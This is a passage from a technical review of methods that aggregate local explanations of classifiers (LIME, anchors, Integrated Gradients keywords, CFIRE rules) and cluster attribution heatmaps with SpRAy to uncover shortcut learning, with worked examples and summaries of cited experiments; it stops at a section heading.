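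The second formula divides by the number of occurrences, which assumes that a word has a similar effect each time it occurs. That assumption is wrong for a word that is decisive for one class but has no effect in documents of other classes. The denominator also leaves out documents where the word's score is zero, which matters because LIME usually keeps a fixed number of words per explanation and gives the rest zero. If a word occurs in 100 documents and LIME keeps it in two, with a score of 0.5 each time, its average is 0.5 instead of the 0.01 it would be across all 100.

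The third formula assumes that important words are specific to a class. For each word $j$, it applies the first formula within each predicted class $c$ and divides the results by their sum to get a distribution $p_{cj}$ over the classes. The entropy $H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$ is zero if all the importance falls in one class and largest if it is spread evenly. Words with high entropy lose most of their score.

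Suppose a sentiment classifier labels half of 1,000 reviews as positive. "The" occurs once in each review and always scores 0.01. "Excellent" occurs in 20 reviews, all labeled positive, and scores 0.4. The misspelling "excelent" occurs once and scores 0.6.

| Word | Total of absolute scores | LIME's formula | Average | Entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10 | **3.16** | 0.01 | 0 |
| excellent | 8 | 2.83 | 0.40 | **2.83** |
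| excelent | 0.6 | 0.77 | **0.60** | 0.77 |

Each formula puts a different word first. The entropy-weighted ranking looks the most sensible, but a small change in the model's predictions could alter it. If the model classified two of the 20 reviews containing "excellent" as negative, the word's score would fall to 0.53, below the misspelling's. It would fall this far because the square roots turn a 90:10 split into 75:25, which has 81% of the maximum entropy. The formula ignores signs, so "excellent" would be penalised even if it pushed all 20 reviews towards the positive class.

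All three formulas also assume that scores from different documents are comparable. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that a score's size depends on the prediction and on how many words the explanation covers, so a word may score higher in a five-word review than in a long one without mattering more to the model in general.

### Why frequent and rare words rise to the top

According to *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023), adding up a word's noisy scores favours frequent words that are irrelevant to the model, while dividing the total by the word's number of occurrences favours words that matter only in a few cases.

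Suppose "the" has no effect, but LIME's scores for it have a sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.0125. The errors average about 0.01 in absolute value, so the absolute scores add up to about 10 over 1,000 reviews and "the" still comes first. Collecting more reviews makes this worse, because the total grows in proportion to their number. If the signs were kept, the errors would mostly cancel, and the sum would typically be about 0.4 in absolute value.

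Rare words with unusually large errors will also tend to top a list ranked by average. Among 5,000 words that occur once and have no effect, the largest absolute score will usually exceed 3.5 standard deviations of the error, whereas the absolute scores of a frequent word with no effect average only 0.8 standard deviations.

A simple correction is to add a few imaginary occurrences with a score of zero before averaging. With five of them, "excellent" gets 8/25 = 0.32, the misspelling 0.6/6 = 0.10 and "the" still about 0.01. The choice of five is arbitrary, though, and a rare word that really is decisive will also move down the list.

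### The removal experiment

To find out which formula describes a model best, van der Linden and colleagues removed words in order of global importance and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They used two tasks:

- **Sentiment.** An LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word, classified sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews. The data set had 3,000 sentences, and accuracy was 85%.
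- **Newsgroups.** A convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words, sorted posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection into 20 topics with about 75% accuracy.

The removal score is the average fall over all steps from zero to $K$ removals:

$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{global}}=\frac{1}{K+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{K} f(x^{0})-f(x^{k})\Big\rangle .$$

Here $x^k$ is a document without its $k$ highest-ranked words, $f$ is the probability of the class originally predicted, and the angle brackets average over documents. A good ranking puts the influential words first, which raises the score. Suppose that removing one word lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and then removing a second lowers it to 0.4. The score is (0 + 0.4 + 0.5)/3 = 0.30. If removing the same words in reverse order lowers the probability to 0.8 and then 0.4, the score is (0 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.20.

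LIME's own formula did only slightly better than removing words at random, and its curve started with the same slope, so the words it ranked highest mattered no more than average. The plain average and the entropy-weighted score both did better, and their curves started more steeply. The plain average was slightly ahead on sentiment, and the entropy-weighted score was ahead on newsgroups. Plots of the top words for each newsgroup also looked more sensible with entropy weighting, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

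Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the number of classes. With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so we learn about both from every explanation. With 20, a word decisive for hockey may have small scores in posts about medicine, which lower its average. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in network, text length and amount of data, so we can't isolate the cause from them.

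### How the removal measure favours a formula

The experiment clearly shows that the formula matters. It is weaker evidence that an average is better, because the best formula depends on how words are removed.

The 2019 version removes each document's own highest-ranked words. Mor and colleagues instead remove only words on a fixed list of the top 20 for a class, so a document containing none of them is unchanged. The table gives the average fall in probability after one removal for each version across the 1,000 reviews, assuming that removing a word lowers the probability by exactly its attribution and that no review contains both spellings of "excellent".

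| Ranking | Remove each review's highest-ranked word | Remove only the word ranked first overall |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's formula | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Average | 0.018 | 0.0006 |
| Entropy-weighted | 0.018 | 0.008 |

In the first version, the test removes "the" from every review under LIME's formula. Under the average, it removes "excellent" or the misspelling where either occurs and "the" elsewhere, so ranking a rare word first carries no penalty. In the second version, the test removes one word from one review under the average. LIME's formula must do better here because it ranks words by total attribution, and the mean fall from removing a word everywhere is that total divided by the number of reviews.

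The first version is also partly circular, since the 2019 study used the same test documents to rank the words and to remove them. If a word occurs once, its global average is its local score in that document. Removing it there tests LIME's explanation of that document, not a general claim. An analyst can avoid this by ranking words on one set of documents and removing them from another.

Both versions have other weaknesses. The formulas rank words by absolute size, but the measure counts a fall in probability as positive and a rise as negative. Removing a word that counts strongly against the predicted class therefore lowers the score, even though the model relies on that word. Late removals also provide little information about a ranking, since a 20-word sentence has no words left after 20 removals.

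Another objection is that removing words creates inputs unlike the training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) discusses this problem and the usual remedy, which is to retrain the model on texts with the words removed. The result then describes the retrained model rather than the deployed one. Comparing with random removal partly controls for the unusual inputs, since removing random words creates them too. There may be no neutral way to remove a feature. In experiments with images, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the replacements that remove information most effectively also move the input away from the data fastest.

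Removal scores are not comparable across models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on how the model works internally. Comparing three formulas on one network is still valid. But the 2019 study also reports a larger gap between its two alternatives on newsgroups than on sentiment, which is hard to interpret because the scores come from different models.

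### Aggregated anchors

Mor and colleagues replace LIME's scores with anchors. A word in a document is an anchor if the classifier nearly always keeps its prediction when the word stays in place and other words change. A language model makes these changes by filling masked positions with words that fit, which produces more natural text than leaving gaps. For each word and class, they count the occurrences that are anchors, $A^+$, and those that are not, $A^-$.

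On these counts, LIME's formula becomes $\sqrt{A^+}$ and the average becomes $A^+/(A^++A^-)$, which reaches its maximum for any word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor. Their own score allows for mistaken anchors. It assumes that a genuine anchor comes from one distribution of words, and that ordinary words and mistaken anchors come from another. If a share $\alpha$ of anchors is genuine, the estimated probability of word $w$ among genuine anchors is

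$$\tilde q(w)=\frac1\alpha\cdot\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w')}-\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big)\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w')}.$$

They set $\alpha$ to one half, so the score is twice the word's share of all anchors, minus its share of all non-anchors. If "the" makes up 2% of anchors and 6% of non-anchors, it gets 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02. If "excellent" makes up 1% of anchors and 0.1% of non-anchors, it gets 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019. A misspelling that appears once among 10,000 anchors and never among non-anchors gets 0.0002. The score thus ranks "excellent" first of the three without a list of stop words or a minimum count.

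They tested the formulas on the language model DeBERTa, which classified tweets about the coronavirus and about a documentary by sentiment, and Amazon reviews of toys and household goods as spam or genuine. The plain average did worst, while LIME's formula and the entropy-weighted score performed similarly to the new one. This reverses the 2019 result for LIME's formula. The table above suggests that the new way of removing words is a large part of the reason, although the explanation method and the models also changed.

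The word lists differ much more than the removal scores do. For genuine toy reviews, the average selects "narrower", "tipping", "mouths" and "files". LIME's formula selects "not", "but", "it" and "the". The new score selects "disappointment", "broke", "small" and "waste", but also "not", "but" and "it". In the coronavirus tweets, "corona" ranks in the top 20 words for positive sentiment by LIME's formula but around 750th by the new score.

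Mor and colleagues accept that the removal score doesn't capture the advantage they see in their lists, so their preference for their own formula over LIME's depends on the lists looking more useful, which is a judgement of plausibility. A model might react to "the", in which case a list without it would be easier to read but less faithful. The removal score also can't be used to identify a single correct list, because faster versions of their method shared only about 80% of their top words with the original and often scored about as well.

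They also tested the model itself. They wrote short sentences containing a top-ranked word, added each to every document of the opposite class, and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. They then repeated this with the word replaced or left out.

| Added sentence | Loss with the top-ranked word | Loss with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| It is just a *small* / usual item. | 60% | 8% |
| This store contained *classic* / board games. | 52% | 0% |
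| I was a bit *disappointed* / unsatisfied with this game's performance. | 32% | 2% |
| The pandemic affected *crude* / (no word) oil prices. | 57% | 7% |

"Disappointed" and "unsatisfied" mean nearly the same, so the model evidently reacts to the particular word. This directly tests a general claim, because the word is added to thousands of documents that were not used to compute its score. But the test used only eight such sentences, all written by hand, and did not include words that the other formulas ranked highly. It therefore shows that these words influence the model, but not that the new formula finds such words better than the other formulas do.

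Using a separate list for each context can also help. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) aggregates explanations separately for each dialogue act (the function of an utterance, such as a request). These lists had higher removal scores than one global list in every setting tested, with two aggregation formulas. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), on detecting dementia from language, still averages per occurrence. It reports each word's signed and absolute means and adds checks that mask and restore high-scoring words.

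### Keywords that survive retraining

Another way to deal with rare words is to keep only words that turn up repeatedly. In *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021) trained the language model XLM-R 100 times to sort web pages into eight types, such as news-like narratives, how-to pages and song lyrics. Each run used a new random split of 38,760 texts. They computed Integrated Gradients for the held-out third, scaled each document's scores to the same overall size, and took the 20 highest-scoring words from each correctly classified document. They then averaged the scores for each class and kept words that were selected in more than 60% of runs and occurred in more than five documents.

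The scaling makes documents more comparable, but it can overcorrect. In a document where no word matters much, it turns the largest of several tiny scores into a large one.

*Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022) studied the method in more detail, raised the threshold to 70%, and showed how bad the unfiltered ranking is. For informational pages, the top ten words included "lollies", "verdant" and "forebears", with average scores of 0.79 to 0.93. Nine of the ten were selected in one run out of 100, and the other in three. The first stable keyword was "abstract", in 45th place with a score of 0.56. Collecting 100 stable keywords for a class meant going down to rank 22,940 on average.

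Rarity accounts for some of this. A word that occurs in one document is in the held-out third in only about 33 runs, so it could not pass the threshold even if every model relied on it. But selection in just one of those runs still indicates an unstable score. The choice of threshold also matters. In 2021, "lollies" passed as a keyword for narratives because 66% of runs selected it. No word passed in either study for transcripts of speech, which the models classified poorly.

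Stability over retraining is evidence about the training procedure and the data. It doesn't show that any one of the 100 models depends on a given keyword, and a deployed model may have quirks that the filter removes.

The other tests in the 2022 study provide less information about the models. They measure how many of a class's 100 keywords are unique to it, how many occur in a typical document of the class, and how much rarer they are in other documents. The comparison included TF-IDF, a standard word-frequency statistic that doesn't use a classifier.

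| Measure | Stable keywords | Linear classifier's keywords | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords unique to the class | 83% | 91% | 30% |
| Keywords found in a typical document of the class | 10.1% | 10.5% | 10.4% |
| How much rarer they are in other documents | 44% | 40% | 44% |

TF-IDF doesn't use the model, so its keywords can't be faithful to it, yet it matches the stable keywords on two of the three measures. These measures therefore assess whether a list describes the texts well. Rönnqvist and colleagues also tuned their thresholds on the same measures, and they count it as an advantage that the method selects more nouns and names and fewer function words. That suits linguists who want to characterise types of web page, but it is a standard of plausibility, not faithfulness. Neither study tested whether removing or inserting a keyword changed a prediction.

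### Rules assembled from local explanations

CFIRE, an algorithm from 2025, avoids averaging scores altogether. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, describe how it works for tables of numerical data:

1. Take all inputs that the model assigns to one class and use a local method to find the important features of each.
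2. Find sets of features that are often important together.
3. Turn each set into a rule that gives a range for every feature in it, such as "income below 20,000 and debt above 5,000".
4. Choose a small number of rules that together cover the class, then repeat for the other classes.

If rules for different classes apply to the same input, CFIRE uses the rule that was most accurate on the data used to build it.

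The main test compares the rules' predictions with the model's on new inputs, using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. Müller and colleagues ran this test on 700 small neural networks across 14 tasks, with three local methods. Unlike a judgement of how sensible the rules look, the test checks them against the model. But it compares only outputs, so a rule based on an exact duplicate of the feature the model uses would also pass.

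Rules with high agreement can also be confusing. On a data set about home-equity loans, the rules built from KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients had F1 scores of 0.87, 0.87 and 0.85. But with KernelSHAP, rules for both classes applied to 79% of inputs, compared with about 30% for the other two methods. Most applicants would therefore meet the conditions for both approval and rejection, and only the tie-break would determine which outcome the rules predicted.

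To reduce this overlap, Müller and colleagues count how often each rule decides a prediction and delete those with the lowest counts. Deleting only the rules that never decided a prediction removed 5% to 16% of all rules, depending on the local method. When they allowed accuracy on the building data to fall by up to 5%, the number of rules fell by 31% to 45% and the overlap by 32% to 47%, while the average F1 score on new data fell by less than 0.1%.

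This pruning brings back the bias against rare cases. A rule that correctly describes the model's behaviour for 1% of inputs decides few predictions, so it is among the first to be removed, and removing it barely changes the F1 score.

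## Do clusters of explanations reveal the model's strategies?

Clustering can reveal rare behaviour that an average or a pruned set of rules would lose, and the analyst doesn't need to know beforehand what the unusual inputs have in common. This is an advantage with images, where splitting the inputs by stated conditions rarely helps because no single pixel value identifies the photographs with a logo in the corner.

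Clustering explanations has revealed a shortcut that people had overlooked, and experiments on the model confirmed it. But when researchers planted very small groups, clustering found some only after a lot of tuning and missed others.

### From heatmaps to clusters

The best-known procedure is spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. Lapuschkin and colleagues apply it to one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of the class.
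2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small grid (20 × 20 cells in their experiments) by adding up the relevance within each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the $k$ heatmaps most similar to it, which produces a similarity graph. They set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of heatmaps, or about 7 for 1,000 heatmaps.
4. Compute the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes the links, and sort its eigenvalues from smallest to largest.
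5. Look for an eigengap, a sudden jump between neighbouring eigenvalues. Its position suggests the number of clusters, and a standard clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to one.
6. Draw the heatmaps as points with t-SNE, an algorithm that tries to place similar items close together on a plane.
7. Look at the images and heatmaps in each cluster and work out what they share.

Steps 4 and 5 rest on a simple property of graphs. Let $W$ be the matrix with a 1 wherever two heatmaps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links. The Laplacian is $L=D-W$, and for any list of numbers $u$, one per heatmap,

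$$u^\top L\,u=\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)}(u_i-u_j)^2 .$$

This sum is zero only if linked heatmaps have the same number. If the graph has three separate pieces, each piece can have its own number, so $L$ has exactly three zero eigenvalues.

If six heatmaps form two groups of three, with links between all members of a group and none between the groups, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the groups changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one eigenvalue is now zero because the graph is connected, but the gap between 0.44 and 3 still indicates two clusters. The gap shrinks as the groups overlap more. In an illustration with four bell-shaped groups centred 2 units apart, Lapuschkin and colleagues get a clear gap after the fourth eigenvalue when each group has a standard deviation of 0.4, but not when it is 0.8. For their image data they use a normalised Laplacian,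 which makes classes of different sizes comparable.

### Source tags and blue borders

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model. Their average precision on horses was similar, at 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier, so the usual performance measure did not suggest a problem with either.

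For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy divided the "horse" heatmaps into four clusters:

- relevance on the horse and rider
- relevance on a source tag, in upright (portrait) images
- relevance on hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping
- relevance on a source tag, in wide (landscape) images

The source tag is a small line of text from an online collection of horse pictures. It appears in about a fifth of the horse images, and nobody had reported it in the years researchers used the collection as a benchmark. The four clusters represent only three strategies, since two of them involve the tag. The tag probably covers different grid cells in upright and wide images, so the clustering algorithm separates the heatmaps even though the model uses the same cue.

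Two comparisons suggest that these clusters came from the classifier. When the researchers clustered the photographs instead of their heatmaps, the eigenvalues indicated a single group. A neural network's heatmaps for the same photographs also formed one group. The results hardly changed with grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 or 50 × 50 cells.

However, the researchers already knew about the tag from reading individual heatmaps, so the horse clusters only show that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. The new finding was about how the neural network classifies aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes, the added strips are usually plain blue sky. There were large gaps between the eigenvalues for this class, and one cluster contained images that the network recognised partly by these strips. Manual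 inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed this.

### Changing the image to confirm a cluster

A cluster of heatmaps shows that LRP puts relevance in the same place for a group of images, but not that the prediction depends on that place. To test this, Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the images. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output stayed almost the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. Padding the aeroplane images differently strongly affected the neural network's output.

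The two tests agree. The tagged car is unlike the images in the dataset, and a model's response to such an input can be hard to interpret, but a horse without a tag is ordinary, since four fifths of the horse images have none. Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier also detected considerably more of the horses in images with the tag than in images without it, while the neural network was largely unaffected by the tag.

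The same comparison is much less informative about hurdles. The presence of a hurdle also seems to affect the neural network's detection rate, although its heatmaps highlight the jumping horse and rider, not the hurdle. Horses clearing a hurdle share a pose and are often photographed from the front, so the comparison can't separate the hurdle's effect from the pose's. Separating them would require removing the hurdles from the images, as the researchers did with the tag.

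### Searching a thousand classes

Reading eigenvalue plots is feasible for 20 classes but not for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million images. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automate part of the search. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language, and researchers use the name for models that are right for the wrong reason.) They describe each heatmap by its entries in the Laplacian's leading eigenvectors, called the spectral embedding. They use these coordinates for both the cluster labels and the plot, so the two agree more closely than before.

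Anders and colleagues then score each class by how well its clusters separate, dividing the scatter between cluster means by the scatter inside clusters. Suppose four heatmaps lie at 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 on one axis, in two clusters of two. Each cluster mean is 0.45 from the overall mean, so the scatter between clusters is 2 × 0.45² = 0.405. Each heatmap is 0.05 from its cluster's mean, so the scatter inside clusters is 4 × 0.05² = 0.01, and the ratio is about 40. If the heatmaps lay at 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, the ratio would be 0.18/0.16, or about 1.1. They average the scores over several clusterings of each class, and a person inspects the classes with the highest averages first.

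A high score only suggests that the model relies on an artefact for that class. The ship classifier that relies on wheelhouses in some photographs and sails in others might also score high, although both strategies are legitimate. Anders and colleagues accept that whether a cue is an artefact often depends on what an expert expects of the model. A low score doesn't rule out an artefact, because a model that used the same one in every image of a class might produce a single cluster.

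For confirmation, they turn the pasting test into a general measure. Let $h(x)$ be the input $x$ with the suspected artefact added, and let $X^-$ be the inputs that lack it. The model's sensitivity to the artefact is the average change in output,

$$S=\frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x\in X^-}\big\lVert f(h(x))-f(x)\big\rVert .$$

A similar formula describes removing an artefact. They expect this to be harder to model than adding one, because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it.

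### A shortcut found mostly by other means

Clustering has little to separate if a shortcut affects nearly every input, as seems to be the case in a study of brain scans. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, used 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex. Researchers usually prepare such scans by skull-stripping, in which software deletes everything outside the brain. The team trained the same kind of network on eight versions of the scans, four with the skull and four without. Each set of four consisted of the ordinary grey images and three black-and-white versions, which keep shapes but remove the texture of the tissue.

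Average accuracy on the grey images was 81.6% with the skull removed and 71.1% with it in place. On the black-and-white images with the skull removed, it was between 78.1% and 81.6%. A network can therefore do nearly as well without any texture, and it does better when software has removed the skull. In the average heatmaps for the stripped scans, most of the relevance was along the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on the outline that skull-stripping creates. Tests on their own local scans support this conclusion, because stripping made almost no difference there (72.9% accuracy with it and 72.3% without).

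Retraining shows only what is sufficient for a new network, so the heatmaps matter. Heatmaps from the networks trained on skull-stripped black-and-white scans had correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 with heatmaps from the network trained on skull-stripped grey scans. For the four networks trained with the skull in place, the correlations were 0.08 to 0.23. The word "shortcut" is debatable, though. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume as a marker, so the outline contains real signs of disease as well as traces of the stripping software.

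SpRAy played a smaller part. Of the three networks plotted side by side, only the one trained on black-and-white scans with the skull had heatmap clusters that matched the division into patients and healthy people. One of its clusters also had relevance in the skull, which Tinauer and colleagues describe as an unexpected strategy for recognising Alzheimer's disease. This is a good lead, but confirming it would require altering the skull in those scans and checking whether the predictions change.

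### Planted routes to the same class

Simulations allow a stricter test because the researchers know the right clusters. Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, generated 1,500 inputs with ten features, each spread evenly between −5 and 5. Two scores determine how likely each of three classes is:

$$\begin{aligned}
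s_1&=4x_1x_2+4x_1+4x_2+\text{minor terms},\\
s_2&=4x_1x_2-4x_1-4x_2+\text{minor terms}.
\end{aligned}$$

The third class always has a score of zero, and the class with the highest score is the most likely. Without the minor terms, the input (3, 3) scores 60 for class 1 and 12 for class 2, so it belongs to class 1. The input (−3, −3) scores 12 and 60, so it belongs to class 2. Both (3, −3) and (−3, 3) score −36 for each of these classes, so they belong to class 3. An input can therefore reach class 3 in two ways, and a good clustering should separate them.

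The researchers trained a boosted-tree model that was 90% accurate and clustered the SHAP values of all features for all three classes. They got four clusters, one for each combination of signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The inputs were spread evenly and a plot of the raw data showed no groups, so the clusters could not have already been present in the data. This is strong evidence that attributions can reveal structure in a model that its inputs lack.

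The formulas also show why it worked. With the interaction split equally, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $4x_1+2x_1x_2$ for the first score and $-4x_1+2x_1x_2$ for the second. The values for $x_2$ follow the same pattern.

| Input | $x_1$, first score | $x_1$, second score | $x_2$, first score | $x_2$, second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | −6 | −30 | −30 | −6 |
| (−3, 3) | −30 | −6 | −6 | −30 |

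The two routes are easy to tell apart because the features swap roles. Without the terms $4x_1$ and $4x_2$, every number in the table would be −18, and no clustering of these values could separate the routes. The same problem occurred with the pure product $x_1x_2$, where inputs with opposite signs had identical attributions. The simulation shows that clusters can recover different routes when features also have effects of their own, but not that they always will.

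The case was also easy because each planted group contained about a quarter of the data and the two decisive features were far stronger than the rest. When Lin and Fukuyama chose a finer clustering, the cluster with two positive features split in two according to one of the minor features. The split reflects a real but small difference, so the number of clusters is partly the analyst's choice.

### The same data, different models

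Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, repeated the simulation with a single decision tree, boosted trees and a neural network. The models were 89%, 94% and 96% accurate, and the SHAP values of all three formed the four planted clusters. The single tree also produced many tiny clusters, which corresponded to its leaves (the end points of its chains of yes/no questions). Those clusters are faithful to the tree but far outnumber the planted routes.

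On handwritten digits, the most accurate model, a convolutional network that got 98% right, had some of the least distinct clusters. Only the digits 5, 7, 8 and 9 formed their own clusters, and the other six merged into one. The boosted trees were slightly less accurate, at 96%, but their SHAP values clustered by digit. Lin and Fukuyama explain that a convolutional network recognises a stroke wherever it occurs. Two images of the same digit can therefore have attributions on different pixels, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison treats them as different.

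SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, on a grid coarse enough to tolerate small shifts. This works well for its two best-known findings, because the source tag sits near the bottom left of the image and the padding always lies along the border. A cue that can appear anywhere, such as a particular breed of dog beside the horse, would be harder to find.

Lin and Fukuyama also applied the method to people with Alzheimer's disease. In the boosted-tree model, two clusters of patients differed in which of two cognitive assessments contributed more to the prediction. The researchers suggest that patients in each cluster might respond better to a different treatment, but the clusters alone can't support that hypothesis because they describe the model, not the disease. The same patients did not form separate groups in the neural network's SHAP values, so the division may be specific to one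 model.

### Groups of ten images

The hardest test comes from Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They built sets of 1,000 images with two classes and an irrelevant cue that was correlated with the class. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class lacks the cue and 98% of the other has it, so each class has ten exceptions, or 1% of the set. In the asymmetric version, half the images in one class have the cue, and only the other class has ten exceptions.

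Four collections of images came in both versions:

- In Squares, the class is the brightness of a small red square and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- In CelebA Smiling, the class is whether a celebrity is smiling and the cue is how opaque a watermark is.
- In CelebA Blond, the class is blond hair and the cue is gender.
- In Camelyon17, the class is whether tissue contains cancer and the cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.

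A fifth dataset, Follicles, has 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The classes are growth stages, and the cue is size, which correlates naturally with stage.

The networks clearly used most of these cues. In the symmetric versions, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 1.8% on Squares, 7.3% on CelebA Smiling and 9.2% on Camelyon17. It was 38.2% on CelebA Blond, so that network relied less on its cue. Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to divide each class into images with and without the cue. The table covers the smaller groups for which they obtained labels. "Correct" is the share of SpRAy's group that belongs there, and the last column is calculated from the others.

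| Images | True size | Size of SpRAy's group | Correct | True members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark square | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright square | 10 | 11 | 81.8% | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright square | 10 | 9 | 100% | 9 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 10 | 30 | 20.0% | 6 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 10 | 12 | 58.3% | 7 |
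| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 72.7% | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 81.8% | 9 |
| Follicles, early stage but large | 125 | 92 | 76.1% | 70 |
| Follicles, growing but small | 114 | 145 | 63.4% | 92 |

The four artificial collections contain 12 planted groups of ten. SpRAy gave labels for seven of them, but at least 70% of the group was correct in only five. It worked consistently only for the simple brightness cue in Squares, and it gave nothing usable for the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling, the healthy tissue in the symmetric version of Camelyon17, or either version of CelebA Blond.

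Even the worst entry contains some information. SpRAy's group of 30 images includes six of the ten exceptions among the 500 images that show no smile, while a random choice of 30 would include fewer than one on average. A person who looked through the group might well notice the watermark. But the group is a poor source of labels, since 24 of the 30 are wrong. This matters because several methods for repairing a model need to know which images have the cue. One of them raised average accuracy across the groups of symmetric CelebA Smiling from 51.3% to 68.7% with the true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's. Such comparisons are noisy because the researchers had only two images of each rare group for choosing settings. Another method did slightly better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones.

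### Help from the known answer

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Delzer and Bender knew which groups they were looking for. They tried attributions from different layers of the network, different numbers of eigenvectors and several ways of preparing the data. The choice of layer mattered most. A middle layer worked best for Squares, and one of the last two usually worked best elsewhere. The four automatic clustering algorithms they compared almost never gave usable labels, so they outlined clusters by hand on plots from t-SNE and from UMAP, a similar algorithm. They doubt that someone who didn't know about the cue could have reproduced the clusters.

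The appearance of the heatmaps did not predict the quality of the clusters. On the CelebA photographs, heatmaps that were easy to read often led to poor clusters, while unattractive heatmaps for Squares led to excellent ones. Cluster quality seems to depend on whether attributions are consistent within a group and different between groups.

The contrast with the horse images has several plausible causes. The source tag was either present or absent, whereas every CelebA Smiling image had a watermark and only its opacity varied. The tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse images, while the planted exceptions made up 2% of their class. The similarity graph also limits how small a separate group can be. Under the rule Lapuschkin and colleagues use, each of 500 heatmaps would have about six neighbours. Ten similar heatmaps could still form a separate piece of the graph, but six or fewer could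 not, because each would need at least one neighbour from outside the group.

SpRAy may have failed on CelebA Blond partly because the network relied less on the cue, but that can't explain all the failures. On the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling, accuracy for the worst group was only 1.0%, so the watermark strongly affected the predictions, but SpRAy still didn't separate the images by opacity.

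In some cases the clusters were clear but did not match the planted cue. On Camelyon17, SpRAy picked out a few images from one hospital that had a black bar across them and happened to be in the same class. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count these as failures to find the intended groups, but they suspect that background colour was correlated with hair colour in their small sample. If so, the network may have learned to use the background, in which case the clusters would be faithful to a strategy that nobody had planted. The researchers had no labels for the background, so they could not measure whether accuracy depended on it. Changing the backgrounds and recording the network's output would test directly whether the network uses them.

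## When do clusters come from the method, the data or the plot?

A classifier that applies one rule to every input can have attributions that form two sharp clusters. Suppose its score is $x_1+x_2$, half the inputs are at (4, 0), the other half are at (0, 4), and the reference point is (2, 2). Each feature's SHAP value is then the feature's value minus 2, so inputs at (4, 0) get the attributions (2, −2) and inputs at (0, 4) get (−2, 2). The gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so clustering the gradients produces a single group.

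The two SHAP clusters describe the classifier correctly. At (4, 0), the first feature raises the score by 2 relative to the reference, and the second lowers it by 2. Someone looking for shortcuts wants this information. If $x_1$ measured a source tag and $x_2$ measured a horse, the first cluster would contain the images whose score comes from the tag. The Fisher vector classifier in the horse study is similar, because its last step is a linear model with the same weights for every image. Its "strategies" are different kinds of evidence that this model adds up.

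A reader who concluded from the clusters that the classifier treats the two groups differently would be wrong, because raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the score by 1 in both. A classifier that outputs $x_1$ when a third feature is positive and $x_2$ otherwise does have two rules. Its gradient for the first two features is (1, 0) under the first rule and (0, 1) under the second, so the gradients separate the two rules.

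Conditional SHAP gives all zero attributions, because every input in the example scores 4 and so the expected score is 4 whichever features are known. It therefore produces one group, while the other version of SHAP produces two.

### Attributions that contain the input values

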